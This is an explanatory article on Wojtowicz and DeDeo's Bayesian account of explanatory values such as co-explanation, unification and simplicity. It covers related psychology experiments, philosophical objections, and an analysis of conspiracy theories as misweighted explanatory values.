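# Simon DeDeo and Zachary Wojtowicz on explanatory values and Bayesian reasoning

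## What puzzle about explanation does the paper address?

An explanation is an account of why something happened or why the world is a certain way. People prefer some explanations of the same event to others. They may prefer the one that fits the facts most closely or the one that connects facts that had seemed unrelated, and even young children tend to prefer simple explanations to elaborate ones. A feature that leads people to prefer an explanation is an explanatory value. If the feature also makes the explanation more likely to be true, so that people ought to prefer it, it is an explanatory virtue.

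In *From Probability to Consilience*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020) tried to show how these values fit together. Zachary Wojtowicz was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University; Simon DeDeo, a former cosmologist, works there and at the Santa Fe Institute. They published the article as an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. In it they propose a framework and use it to reinterpret other people's experiments, without collecting new data.

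Laboratory studies and the philosophy of science have identified many standards for a good explanation, such as simplicity and breadth. But Bayesian models of cognition, which treat thinking as updating degrees of belief in light of evidence, use a single standard, the posterior, or how strongly someone should believe an explanation given the evidence. A reasoner who already knew the posterior of every candidate would have no further use for simplicity or breadth. The puzzle is therefore whether people's many standards lead them away from what the evidence supports or are a way of carrying out Bayesian reasoning. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think the second is true, provided people weigh the standards properly. The puzzle also has practical importance. DeDeo remarks in *What makes an explanation good enough?*, a news item about the paper, that in the most divisive public arguments "we often agree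 on the facts. We disagree on the explanations."

### Bayes' rule and its logarithm

Bayes' rule gives the posterior of an explanation $E$ after some data $x$:

$$p(E \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid E)\, p(E)}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(E)$ is the prior, which is how strongly someone believed the explanation before seeing the data, and $p(x \mid E)$ is the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the explanation is true. The denominator is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

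Suppose someone comes home in the evening and the hall light doesn't turn on. Either the bulb has failed or the power is out, and failed bulbs are, say, ten times as common as power cuts. Both explanations predict a dark hall, so the odds remain ten to one in favor of the bulb. Then the person sees through the window that the street lamps are off too. A power cut would make this nearly certain, but if only the bulb had failed, the lamps would be off for some unrelated reason on perhaps one evening in a hundred. The dark street lamps are therefore about a hundred times as likely if the power is out, so the odds are now ten to one in favor of a power cut.

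Every step in that calculation is a multiplication. Taking logarithms turns it into addition, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. In powers of ten, the bulb starts with a lead of 1, the dark hall adds 0, the street lamps add −2, and the total is −1. In general,

$$\log p(E \mid x) = \log p(x \mid E) + \log p(E) - \log p(x)$$

Taking logarithms doesn't change the ranking of explanations, since a larger probability always has a larger logarithm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo like the additive form partly because it resembles how people seem to weigh an explanation's good and bad points and add them up. It also lets them split the total into terms and match each one with a value that psychologists or philosophers had already described.

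### What people prefer in the laboratory

Some of the evidence DeDeo and Wojtowicz try to explain is decades old. In *Correlated symptoms and simulated medical classification*, Medin, Altom and colleagues (1982) had subjects learn about fictitious diseases from invented case histories. Some symptoms tended to occur together, while others varied independently. The subjects then judged which patient in each of several new pairs was more likely to have the disease. Across four experiments, they tended to pick the patient whose symptoms matched the correlation they had learned, even when that patient had fewer of the typical symptoms.

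Medin and colleagues designed the task to test models in which people score each symptom separately and add up the scores. Such models cannot easily produce this result, but Bayes' rule can account for it. If a disease nearly always produces two symptoms together, a patient with that disease is unlikely to have one without the other. Wojtowicz and DeDeo interpret the subjects' answers as a preference for co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation predicts the facts together than one by one.

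It is harder to tell whether people value simplicity for its own sake or because simpler explanations are more probable. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine they were doctors on the planet Zorg, where an alien called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases cause one symptom each. When students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. But they may have chosen it because it was more probable, since catching one disease is more likely than catching two if all three are about equally rare.

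In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. The single disease always affected 50 of them, and the other figures varied across eight conditions. In the most extreme condition, 610 aliens had one of the other two diseases and 620 had the other, which makes having both about ten times as likely as having the single disease if the two are independent. Even then, 39% chose the single disease. The students did respond to the frequencies, and the analysis found no reliable difference between how much they responded and how much Bayes' rule says they should. But unlike an ideal reasoner, they behaved as a group as if one disease were about four times as likely as two before they took account of the numbers (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 6). When two diseases were twice as likely as one, multiplying the odds for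 the single disease by four turns 1:2 into 2:1, and 67% of the students in that condition chose the single disease.

The factor of four depends on treating the share of people who choose an explanation as a degree of belief, though no student reported odds of four to one. Still, Lombrozo found other signs that simplicity affected judgements of probability. In a third experiment, 108 participants watched the test results of individual aliens on a screen and then estimated how common each disease was. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, those who had chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen the pair estimated it at 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%.

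The preference shrank in Lombrozo's fourth experiment, when one group also learned how many aliens had both diseases at once. Only 17% of that group chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the earlier experiment. Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, likewise told 221 Japanese undergraduates the joint probability of two causes and found that simplicity had no effect on how probable the students judged an explanation. This evidence suggests that people use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they lack or find hard to work out. Bayes' rule can accommodate a preference for simplicity through the prior, but it does not require simple explanations to have a high prior.

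People do not always prefer simple explanations. Among the 544 adults in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, the preference for one cause over two was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain, weaker when two causes jointly produced a single effect, and reversed under another causal structure. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people want an explanation about as complex as the event it explains. They wrote short scenarios, such as a university having a great year, with either one or three details of the success. On a nine-point scale, 286 participants expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex for the three-detail versions (5.59 against 4.95). A further 201 people wrote their own explanations, and raters who did not know which version each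 writer had seen judged the explanations of the detailed scenarios more complex. Those explanations were longer but did not name reliably more causes.

To check that longer scenarios were not just prompting longer answers, Lim and Oppenheimer ran another study in which every scenario had two details and only the mix of good and bad news changed. Mixed news also led people to expect a more complex explanation (5.67 against 5.15). In their third study, 523 people rated explanations that others had written. Satisfaction rose with complexity, by about half a point per step for the detailed scenarios and a quarter of a point for the plain ones. This only partly supports matching, because if people strictly matched complexity, they would be less satisfied with a complex explanation of a simple event. It also suggests that "simple" covers at least two things, the number of causes and how much is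 said about them.

The finding that fits worst with a Bayesian account concerns effects nobody has checked. In *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010) told participants about spells. Delimenta causes lumps and spots, and Homorula causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, and nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps. Thirty people answered four such problems in their own words. They gave the narrower spell as the most satisfying explanation 72% of the time, the broader one 7%, and neither in the remaining cases.

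Another version ruled out some obvious justifications for this preference. Khemlani and colleagues told participants that each spell always causes its symptoms and that people cast both equally often. The priors are then equal, both spells predict the lumps with certainty, and there is no evidence about the bumps. The two spells are therefore equally likely under Bayes' rule, yet participants who had to pick one picked the narrower spell 80% of the time. People also showed a weaker preference for narrow explanations of odd everyday events. For example, they could attribute George dyeing his hair black and then shaving his head to lice or a mid-life crisis. Across ten such events, they chose the narrower explanation 64% of the time.

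Researchers have since disputed whether this is an error of reasoning. Stephan (2023) ran six experiments with 2,200 participants and found the bias less robust than earlier work had claimed. It depended on the wording of the question and on whether people assumed that the missing symptom would have been easy to notice. If bumps are hard to miss and nobody has mentioned any, that is some evidence against Homorula, and a Bayesian would lean the same way as the participants. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The latent scope bias*, replied that the effect is robust and replicable. Shimojo and colleagues had also found a large effect of unobserved symptoms in the same study where simplicity had no effect. The bias therefore seems real, but it is still unclear how much of it is a mistake.

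### Inference to the best explanation

Philosophers had been arguing over a version of the same puzzle for decades. In 1965 Gilbert Harman gave the name "inference to the best explanation" to the practice of believing a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Peter Lipton later distinguished how "lovely" an explanation is, for instance in its simplicity or breadth, from how likely it is, and held that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. But Bayes' rule already fixes how belief should respond to evidence, so it is unclear what loveliness could add.

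Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that someone who follows Bayes' rule and then gives the best explanation a little extra credit for being the best can be exploited. A bookmaker who knows this habit can offer a series of bets that each seem fair to that person but together lose money whatever happens. Igor Douven agrees that the two ways of reasoning can conflict but does not conclude that we should therefore follow Bayes' rule. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) describes related simulations in which Bayes' rule minimises inaccuracy on average over the long run, while a rule that rewards good explanations can do better for someone who wants to be mostly right soon.

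Other philosophers see no conflict. Lipton thought that explanatory considerations help people estimate the probabilities required by Bayes' rule, which they can seldom calculate directly. Jonathan Weisberg argued that explanation helps determine which priors are reasonable. Leah Henderson went further, arguing that a preference for good explanations emerges from Bayesian reasoning itself and doesn't have to be added from outside.

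Bayesian reasoning can favour simpler hypotheses without a separate rule for simplicity, and the Bayesian version of Occam's razor is a standard illustration. A hypothesis that allows ten outcomes equally gives each a probability of one tenth, while one that allows only two of them equally gives each a probability of one half. If one of those two outcomes occurs, the odds of the stricter hypothesis against the more flexible one rise by a factor of five.

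Wojtowicz and DeDeo side with Henderson and offer their framework as a preliminary account of how the preferences emerge. They also place van Fraassen on this side, which makes some sense because his argument counts only against giving explanation a bonus on top of Bayes' rule, not against explanatory values that are already part of the calculation. They concede that inference to the best explanation ends with someone accepting a single explanation, whereas Bayes' rule only determines how strongly to believe each one. To accept one, a Bayesian has to add a rule, such as choosing the explanation with the highest posterior.

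### Whewell's consilience

The word "consilience" in the paper's title comes from William Whewell, the nineteenth-century English philosopher and historian of science. Whewell spoke of a "consilience of inductions" when a generalisation drawn from one class of facts agrees with a generalisation drawn from a different class. His main example was Newton's theory of gravitation. Astronomers had inferred the force from the way the sun and planets disturb one another's motions, and it then explained the precession of the equinoxes, a slow drift in the direction of the Earth's axis that had seemed unrelated. Whewell held that such an agreement "cannot be the work of chance". He added that such a theory becomes more unified as it explains more, because it already contains what it needs to explain the new facts.

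In Wojtowicz and DeDeo's view, a consilient theory joins facts that had seemed unrelated and passes a test that nobody designed it to pass. Khemlani and colleagues also trace the idea of explanatory scope back to Whewell, although their participants tended to avoid the broader explanation. Timing may explain the difference, since Whewell was praising theories whose further consequences had already come true, while Daryl's bumps were still unconfirmed. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's framework reflects this difference, with one set of values for judging an explanation against data in hand and another for judging it before any data arrive.

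## How does Bayes' rule divide into explanatory values, and does the division succeed?

The values for judging an explanation against data come from the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and those for judging it beforehand come from the prior. Wojtowicz and DeDeo split each of these again. For an explanation $E$ and a set of facts $x = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, their central formula is

$$\log p(E \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{p(x \mid E)}{\prod_{i} p(x_i \mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} \log T_j(E)}_{\text{theoretical values}} + \underbrace{\log \pi(E)}_{\text{contextual prior}} + c$$

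Descriptiveness is how well the explanation predicts each fact on its own. It is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the explanation gives to the individual facts. The co-explanation term divides the probability of all the facts together by what that probability would be if the facts were independent.

Theoretical values are features, such as simplicity, that someone can judge without looking at the data, and each $T_j$ is a score for one of them. The contextual prior covers whatever else a person knows about explanations of that kind. For example, a mechanic may suspect the insulation in a certain Volkswagen just because it has failed in so many others. The constant $c$ is the normalising term, which doesn't affect comparisons between explanations.

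### A student who takes French and neuroscience

DeDeo gave an example of co-explanation in a 2021 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Simon DeDeo on How Explanations Work and Why They Sometimes Fail*. An undergraduate has taken a class in French and a class in neuroscience. The student may just happen to like both subjects, or may be majoring in linguistics, which would connect the two choices.

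An example with invented numbers illustrates the terms. Explanation A is that students at this college follow separate interests, so each has a 0.2 chance of taking French and, independently, a 0.2 chance of taking neuroscience. Explanation B is that some students follow a linguistics major that includes both.

| Courses taken | Probability under A | Probability under B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.04 | 0.16 |
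| French only | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Neuroscience only | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Explanations A and B both give each course, taken alone, a probability of 0.2. In base-2 logarithms, where one bit is a factor of two, this is −2.32 bits per course, so both explanations have a descriptiveness of −4.64 bits. B also has 2 bits of co-explanation, because it makes the combination four times as likely as it would be if the courses were independent, while A has none.

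Now suppose that B initially seemed only an eighth as probable as A, perhaps because few colleges of this size teach linguistics. B then starts 3 bits behind and gains 2 from the first student, so A is still ahead by two to one. If a second student, picked at random, has also taken both courses, B gains another 2 bits and leads by two to one.

Co-explanation can also be negative. If the first student had taken only French, B would have scored −2, because it leads us to expect the courses to go together. And an explanation can account for everything without any co-explanation. If the college required everyone to take both courses, each would have a probability of 1, the best possible descriptiveness, but knowing about one course would tell us nothing new about the other. As Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out, an explanation can link facts only if it allows them to vary.

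### Power and unification

Two of the theoretical values are forecasts of the empirical ones. Power is the descriptiveness an explanation would be expected to have if it were true, and unification is the co-explanation it would be expected to have if it were true:

$$\text{power}(E) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid E)\Big], \qquad \text{unification}(E) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\log \frac{p(x \mid E)}{\prod_i p(x_i \mid E)}\Big]$$

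The symbol $\mathbb{E}_E$ means an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities under $E$. Under B, 16% of students take both courses, and each would give B 2 bits of co-explanation. Another 8% take just one course and would each give −2 bits, while the 76% who take neither would each give about 0.25. B's unification is the average of these values, about 0.35 bits, while A's is zero. Both explanations have a power of −1.44 bits.

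We can therefore work out unification before meeting any students, but co-explanation depends on which student we meet. DeDeo suggests that unification is probably what the philosopher Thomas Kuhn meant by a theory's fruitfulness, its promise of explaining things nobody has looked at yet.

It is less clear whether more power or unification is desirable in an explanation. Powerful explanations make definite predictions, so they are easier to refute and easier to learn from experience. Unifying explanations offer even more to check. With ten features of the world to observe, there are ten single predictions to test, 45 pairs, and over a thousand combinations of two or more. But the world may not be that predictable, and then choosing a vaguer explanation is more open-minded.

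The physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy turns this caution into a rule. It favours the explanation with the least precision, where precision is power plus unification, on the grounds that it assumes the least. If we know only that a fifth of students take each course, the principle selects A, which has a precision of −1.44 bits, over B, which has −1.10.

Bayes' rule doesn't settle whether the prior should also favor B for its unification. B already gains 2 bits through the likelihood when its risky prediction comes true. Any credit in the prior would be added to that, and B would get it before there was any evidence. Cabrera (2017) makes a related point in *Can There Be a Bayesian Explanationism?*, that some listed explanatory virtues are "informational", meaning that they add content to a hypothesis without making it more probable.

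### Simplicity

In the paper, unification measures how strongly an explanation ties observations together, while parsimony concerns the number of hidden causes or parameters it has. An explanation can have either one without the other. B, for instance, is more unified than A but less parsimonious, because it adds a major to the students' interests. DeDeo says he confused unification with simplicity when he began the work, and Carroll confused them during the interview. To show the difference, DeDeo imagines someone whose bus is late on the day their watch stops. A conspiracy that bribed the watch repairer and delayed the bus would connect the two facts, but it is a very elaborate explanation.

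Concision, by contrast, measures how long an explanation is. That depends on the language, since an idea that takes a page in English may take one line in algebra. One way around this is to measure the length of the shortest computer program that prints the explanation. This length, the Kolmogorov complexity, changes by no more than a fixed amount when we switch programming languages. DeDeo thinks it has some claim to be the right definition of simplicity, though he leaves open whether people should value it.

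No general method can calculate it. Running every program, from the shortest up, until one prints the explanation doesn't work because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. When one program prints the explanation, a shorter one may still be running, and it might print the explanation later or run for ever.

A version of Berry's paradox shows that no cleverer method would work either. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any text. We could then write a short program that searches for the first text with a complexity of more than a million bits and prints it. But that short program would describe the text in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the text's calculated complexity.

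A short program puts an upper limit on the complexity, but in general we can't know how far below that limit the true value lies. DeDeo therefore says we might already have the simplest theory of something and never know it. There are exceptions for very plain theories, and he mentions Markov models, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Otherwise, people have to rely on rough substitutes such as counting words or causes, and these can disagree.

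### Which weights does Bayes' rule fix?

Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up exactly to the log-likelihood. Descriptiveness is the logarithm of a product, and co-explanation is the logarithm of the ratio of the likelihood to that product, so the product cancels when the two are added. Both terms have a weight of one, so anyone who accepts Bayes' rule has to count a bit of descriptiveness the same as a bit of co-explanation.

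Another reason for equal weights is that the boundary between the two values depends on how we describe the facts. Suppose the college instead records whether a student takes French and whether the student's two choices match (both courses or neither), which is the same information in another form. B's descriptiveness rises from −4.64 to −2.44 bits and its co-explanation falls from 2 to −0.20, but the total is −2.64 either way, so with equal weights the description makes no difference. Someone who ignored co-explanation would find that the evidence favours neither explanation under the old description but favours B by 0.44 bits under the new one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a medical example, in which doctors replace one of two measurements with the difference between them.

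Bayes' rule does not fix the weights of the theoretical values, which make up the prior. The formula adds them up with no visible weights, but the scores $T_j$ can be anything. Squaring a score doubles its weight, and the result is still a legitimate prior. The paper traces bad reasoning to "deviations from equal weighting", which seems to cover every value, although the paper also allows that the right amount of simplicity varies with the subject. DeDeo was more careful when Carroll asked whether the right balance follows from Bayes' theorem. He answered that it does for the two empirical values, which get equal weight, but that he and Wojtowicz have no ideal weighting for the theoretical ones. He added that attempts to justify simplicity tend to be circular. People say we should prefer simple theories because the universe is simple, and when pressed they say that a simple universe is the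 simplest explanation of what we see.

So the division of the likelihood is mathematical, but the division of the prior is a proposal about how to classify what people care about. It could be a good one, though the formula gives no evidence for it.

### Objections from philosophers

Carroll's interview is about the paper itself. The philosophers whose arguments are most relevant to the paper were debating one another about whether explanation fits into Bayes' rule in general.

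One difficulty is that the formula scores any hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations, whether or not it explains them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo agree that explanation is more than prediction, but no term in the formula captures the difference. Lange (2020), in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, illustrates the problem with an example directed at the philosopher Samir Okasha. Jones has an infection. One hypothesis, that Jones touched infected matter, has a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 0.2. Another, that Jones's blood contains antibodies to the infection, has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.4. The antibody hypothesis has the higher prior and likelihood, and ends up twenty times as probable, but the antibodies can't explain the infection because the infection causes them.

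Lowering the prior for antibodies would be the wrong fix, since Jones is no less likely to have them just because they don't explain the infection. A better reply comes from *How good is an explanation?*, where Glass (2023) says that his own measure only ranks hypotheses that have already qualified as explanations on other grounds. Wojtowicz and DeDeo could say the same of their formula, but it would then depend on a separate account of what explaining is. Woodward (2024) would probably welcome this, since he holds in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry* that finding explanations is a goal of its own, which looking for simplicity or unifying power can't replace.

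Lange's main argument is about where explanatory quality belongs. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn are brightest when they are opposite the sun in our sky. In Copernicus's model this follows from the geometry, because the Earth is then passing between the planet and the sun. Ptolemy's model puts the Earth at the centre and moves each planet on a small circle whose centre goes round the Earth. It gives the right result only if every small circle turns exactly in step with the sun, and there is no apparent reason why they all would.

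Ptolemy's model has a loose version and a tuned one. The loose version leaves the speeds open, which makes the observed pattern very improbable, so its likelihood is low. The tuned version specifies the right speeds and predicts the pattern with certainty, but such special speeds were improbable to begin with, so its prior is low. Lange says both versions have the same defect, a suspicious coincidence, and that a good account of explanation should put this defect in the same place for both. He is criticizing Okasha, Peter Lipton and Timothy McGrew, but Wojtowicz and DeDeo also divide explanatory quality between likelihood and prior.

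They can reply that the two versions receive the same penalty. Suppose that one in a hundred settings of the speeds produces the pattern and that all settings are equally likely. The loose version then has a likelihood of 1/100, while the tuned version has a likelihood of 1 but only 1/100 of the loose version's prior. The products of prior and likelihood are equal, as they should be, because the pattern rules out every setting the loose version allows except the tuned one.

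Lange accepts that this approach gets the right answer but objects that it does so for the wrong reason. This objection is weak against Bayesian reasoning, since the total determines belief, but stronger against a theory of psychology. Wojtowicz and DeDeo want each term to match something people notice, but a person who complains of a suspicious coincidence seems to notice one fault, for which the formula has two terms.

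Another objection is that explanation is dispensable if it only tracks Bayes' rule. Prasetya, in *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d*, which does not cite Wojtowicz and DeDeo, describes this as a common complaint against treating explanation as a shortcut to Bayesian answers. Dellsén (2018) had already replied with an example in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation*. A detective finds a woman shot dead, with no suicide note, after her brother reports the death. The detective suspects the brother rather than suicide, which would leave the missing note unexplained, or a hired assassin, because assassins are rare. Ordinary people can make these comparisons without calculating probabilities.

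Dellsén adds that such reasoning can only rank the available hypotheses, because the true one may not be among them. This is a minor problem for Wojtowicz and DeDeo, since their formula also only compares hypotheses. A bigger problem is that their definition of co-explanation contains the full likelihood, so nobody can calculate co-explanation exactly without already having the likelihood it is supposed to help find. Co-explanation saves effort only if people find it easier to sense that facts fit together than to work out a joint probability.

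Douven (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that people depart from Bayes' rule and are sometimes right to. He describes an experiment he ran with Jonah Schupbach. One urn held 30 black balls and 10 white, and another held 15 black and 25 white. A coin toss decided which urn the experimenter would use, and participants watched ten balls drawn from it one at a time. After each ball, they rated how well each urn explained the draws so far and how likely it was that the first urn was in use. A model that included both the correct probabilities and the explanation ratings predicted their probability estimates much better than the correct probabilities alone. The set-up fixed the priors and likelihoods, so explanation had no obvious way to affect the estimates through either.

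Douven and Schupbach later replaced the participants' ratings with scores calculated from formulas, and these improved the predictions too. This counts against the reply that the participants misjudged the probabilities and that their ratings reflected the same misjudgements. Wojtowicz and DeDeo could instead treat the effect as a change of weights. One of the successful formulas, from the mathematician I. J. Good, is $\log [p(x \mid E)/p(x)]$. Adding a multiple of this to the log-posterior is the same as giving the likelihood extra weight.

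They would call that an imbalance, but Douven thinks it can be sensible when learning quickly matters more than average accuracy. Douven also notes that someone who looks ahead before accepting any bets can avoid the guaranteed losses in van Fraassen's argument. The case for equal weights therefore depends on aiming for the degrees of belief that Bayes' rule prescribes, and the formula can't establish that this should always be the aim.

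Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that the mathematics of co-explanation matches a measure Wayne Myrvold published in 2003. But as Glass restates it, Myrvold's measure also subtracts how strongly the facts were connected before anyone considered the explanation. If A and B are the only candidates, the subtracted amount is about 0.42 bits, so B scores 1.58 and A scores −0.42. The gap is still 2 bits, and the subtraction never changes the ranking of explanations for the same facts. The paper mainly adds the link to psychology and the pairing of each empirical value with a theoretical one.

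Glass, who does not cite the paper, uses similar ingredients and reaches a different conclusion. In *Information and Explanatory Goodness* (2023), he argues that the prior should have only half the weight of the likelihood when we judge how good an explanation is. His reason is that a good explanation must remove more surprise from the facts than it adds through its own complexity, and within the family of measures that Good proposed, only a weight of one half satisfies this condition. In the student example, B's disadvantage on the prior falls from 3 bits to 1.5, while its advantage on the likelihood stays at 2. B is then the better explanation by half a bit, even though A is still twice as likely to be true.

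Wojtowicz and DeDeo can answer that Glass is measuring something other than how much to believe an explanation. But if Glass is right that the better explanation can be the less probable one, then people who prefer B may be calculating the odds correctly, and we can't tell from their preference alone whether they are reasoning badly.

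## How does explanation go wrong when the values are out of balance?

Wojtowicz and DeDeo think that people who explain badly use the same values as people who explain well, but give some too much weight and others too little. In the student example, after one student has taken both courses, B (the linguistics major) is 3 bits behind A (separate interests) on the prior and 2 bits ahead on co-explanation, so A leads by two to one. Someone who counts co-explanation double gives B 4 bits instead of 2, which is enough to put B ahead by two to one.

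Giving a value too little weight also does harm. A and B are equally descriptive, so someone who ignored co-explanation would keep favouring A by eight to one, no matter how many students turned up in both classes.

In this example, though, the double weight would not mislead anyone for ever. If A is true, a student picked at random counts against B by about 0.4 bits on average, since many students take just one of the courses, and the double weight makes that 0.8. After some large swings in belief, the person would give up B. For the error to last, something must also distort which students the person hears about. Wojtowicz and DeDeo think values guide what people look for as well as how they judge it, which suggests how this might happen. Someone who believes a stereotype may ask whether people belong to the group only when they show the expected behaviour, and so never notice the members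 who don't show it.

### Some familiar errors

Too much attention to descriptiveness produces correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Suppose a newspaper reports a minister's resignation, and it would do so with a probability of 0.8 if the story were true and 0.2 if it were false. A second newspaper always copies the first. Scored separately, each report favours the resignation by 2 bits, for a total of 4 bits, or sixteen to one. But the second report adds no evidence, so the correct total is 2 bits, or four to one. The co-explanation term is 0.32 bits if the story is true and 2.32 if it is false, and this difference removes the extra 2 bits. Adding separate scores works well enough when the pieces of evidence are independent, as in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's example of averaging a student's grades.

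DeDeo and Wojtowicz attribute overgeneralisation to putting too much weight on co-explanation or unification. Someone who overgeneralises applies one explanation to every case and allows no exceptions. Economists once proposed a general law, known as the Phillips curve, that inflation falls when unemployment rises. If the law holds, each figure helps predict the other. Someone who valued that link too much would keep the law even after several years in which both figures rose.

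The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem, people read a description of Linda, who is politically active, and many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose that one teller in ten is a feminist, and that the description fits half of the feminist tellers and one in twenty of the others. Adding "feminist" then makes the description about 5.3 times as likely but divides the prior by ten, so the longer answer is only about half as probable as the shorter one. Doubling the weight of the likelihood squares the 5.3 to about 28, which makes the longer answer seem nearly three times as probable as the shorter one. Wojtowicz and DeDeo blame co-explanation in particular, because feminism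 ties Linda's various activities together.

Linda's case also shows why preferring an explanation is weak evidence that someone weighs a value wrongly. Doubling the weight on the likelihood ranks explanations the same way as halving the weight on the prior, which Glass recommends for judging how good an explanation is. By that measure, "feminist bank teller" is the better explanation of Linda's activities. People who choose it may be judging explanations well, although they were asked which description is more probable.

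### Conspiracy theories

Psychologists describe conspiracy theories in ways that seem to conflict. *The Relationship between the Need for Closure and Coronavirus Fear* calls them simple explanations of complex events, while *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* calls them complex because they require many people to act together. Wojtowicz and DeDeo can agree with both. A conspiracy theory is unified, since it attributes everything to one hidden group, but it isn't parsimonious. It looks simple at first, but believers then have to add to it to explain contrary evidence and why nobody has exposed the plot.

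DeDeo gave Carroll an example involving an anomalous fact. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh blew up a federal building in Oklahoma City with a bomb in a parked truck. As DeDeo tells it, the planning was so careful that investigators had no leads at first. But McVeigh sped away in a car without number plates, and a police officer stopped him, noticed a gun and arrested him. He had been in jail for three days before anyone connected him with the bombing. His carelessness seemed at odds with such careful planning, and some people concluded that he was a scapegoat for a government plot.

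Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the careless escape had a 1 in 100 chance on the ordinary account and was certain if there was a plot. The escape then favors the plot by a factor of 100. But the plot also needs a murderous agency, complicit police and silent journalists, and if each of these makes it ten times less likely, it loses a factor of 1,000. If the two accounts were otherwise equal, the ordinary one would be ahead by ten to one. Glass makes a similar point about theories built to fit the facts, which is that a conspiracy theory may entail everything it was meant to explain and still be a very poor explanation because it was so unlikely to begin with.

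DeDeo treats the McVeigh theory as a case of overvalued descriptiveness, the wish to account for every last detail. But the anomaly is a combination of two facts, a careful plan and a careless escape. Neither is surprising in a bomber on its own, but the ordinary account makes them improbable together, so the anomaly involves co-explanation. If we weight the values equally, it makes no difference how we divide up the facts, but we can't claim that someone overrates one value without knowing how that person divides them. Wojtowicz and DeDeo list the choice of categories among their open questions.

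DeDeo's other example involves a surprising link. A stranger in a café in Santa Fe told him about the "sovereign citizen" theory. According to this theory, the US government gave every citizen a second, fictitious identity, and only this identity has to pay taxes and obey the law. The government supposedly writes the fictitious name in capital letters. DeDeo looked at his driving licence, saw his name in capitals, and felt for a moment that there was something to the theory.

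The licence connected a story about nineteenth-century government borrowing with an object in DeDeo's own wallet, but it was almost no evidence for the theory. If the licensing office prints everyone's name in capitals, DeDeo's name would appear that way whether or not the theory were true. DeDeo thinks the theory impresses people because they find the link itself too attractive. But a person could also be impressed because they hadn't thought of the dull explanation, and one reminder would then be enough to correct them. If they gave such links too much weight, the reminder wouldn't change that, and it would also affect how they judged the next coincidence.

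Some conspiracies are real, as Wojtowicz and DeDeo acknowledge, and the evidence for one can be compelling. *The Paradox of Conspiracy Theory* contrasts a definition that makes conspiracy theories false beliefs with a neutral one that covers any explanation of events by a small group's secret and selfish actions. The imbalance account needs the neutral definition, because people can believe in a real plot for bad reasons or an imaginary one for good reasons. The account also suits some theories better than others. According to *How conspiracy theories are defined*, most academic definitions leave open how large an event the theory must explain, and a theory that a company hid a vaccine's side effects need not unify much.

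Unification is also hard to reconcile with resistance to falsification, another feature that *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* mentions. Believers can attribute any contrary evidence to the plotters. But a unifying explanation, in Wojtowicz and DeDeo's sense, makes risky predictions about which facts go together, and a plot that could produce any evidence makes no such predictions. It has to spread its probability over so many outcomes that it gives little to the one that occurs. Believers who feel that the plot explains everything may be adjusting the story afterwards and then crediting it with a prediction. If so, they have miscalculated the likelihood, which is a different mistake from giving the likelihood too much weight.

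### Where the weights might come from

DeDeo told Carroll that even children like co-explanation, but he thinks training changes how much people value it. Physics teachers reward students for liking simple theories, while anthropologists learn that human societies are seldom simple. When DeDeo was new to the Santa Fe Institute, he saw a simulation of early settlement in the American Southwest and was annoyed that it had two kinds of houses. An anthropologist objected that it had no wild turkeys, and DeDeo came to think the anthropologist was right.

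DeDeo also thinks a whole community can acquire a value. He, Gabe Salmon and Will Thompson used software to find recurring topics in the Royal Society of London's journal, from the seventeenth century to 1887, and to track which ones authors combined. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists the study as in preparation in 2021, and he summarised the results for Carroll. For roughly the first hundred years, authors combined topics almost arbitrarily. Later they began to prefer topics that reliably went together, such as electricity and magnetism or agriculture and geology. They were connecting magnetism with light forty or fifty years before Heinrich Hertz's work appeared at the end of the period.

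DeDeo dates the change to the early 1800s, but also says that the model placed its start in the issue with Benjamin Franklin's 1752 kite experiment. The authors' values may not have changed at all. DeDeo allows that earlier authors may have wanted to link ideas without agreeing on how. They may also have known less. Even an author whose values never changed would start writing about electricity and magnetism together once experiments had connected them.

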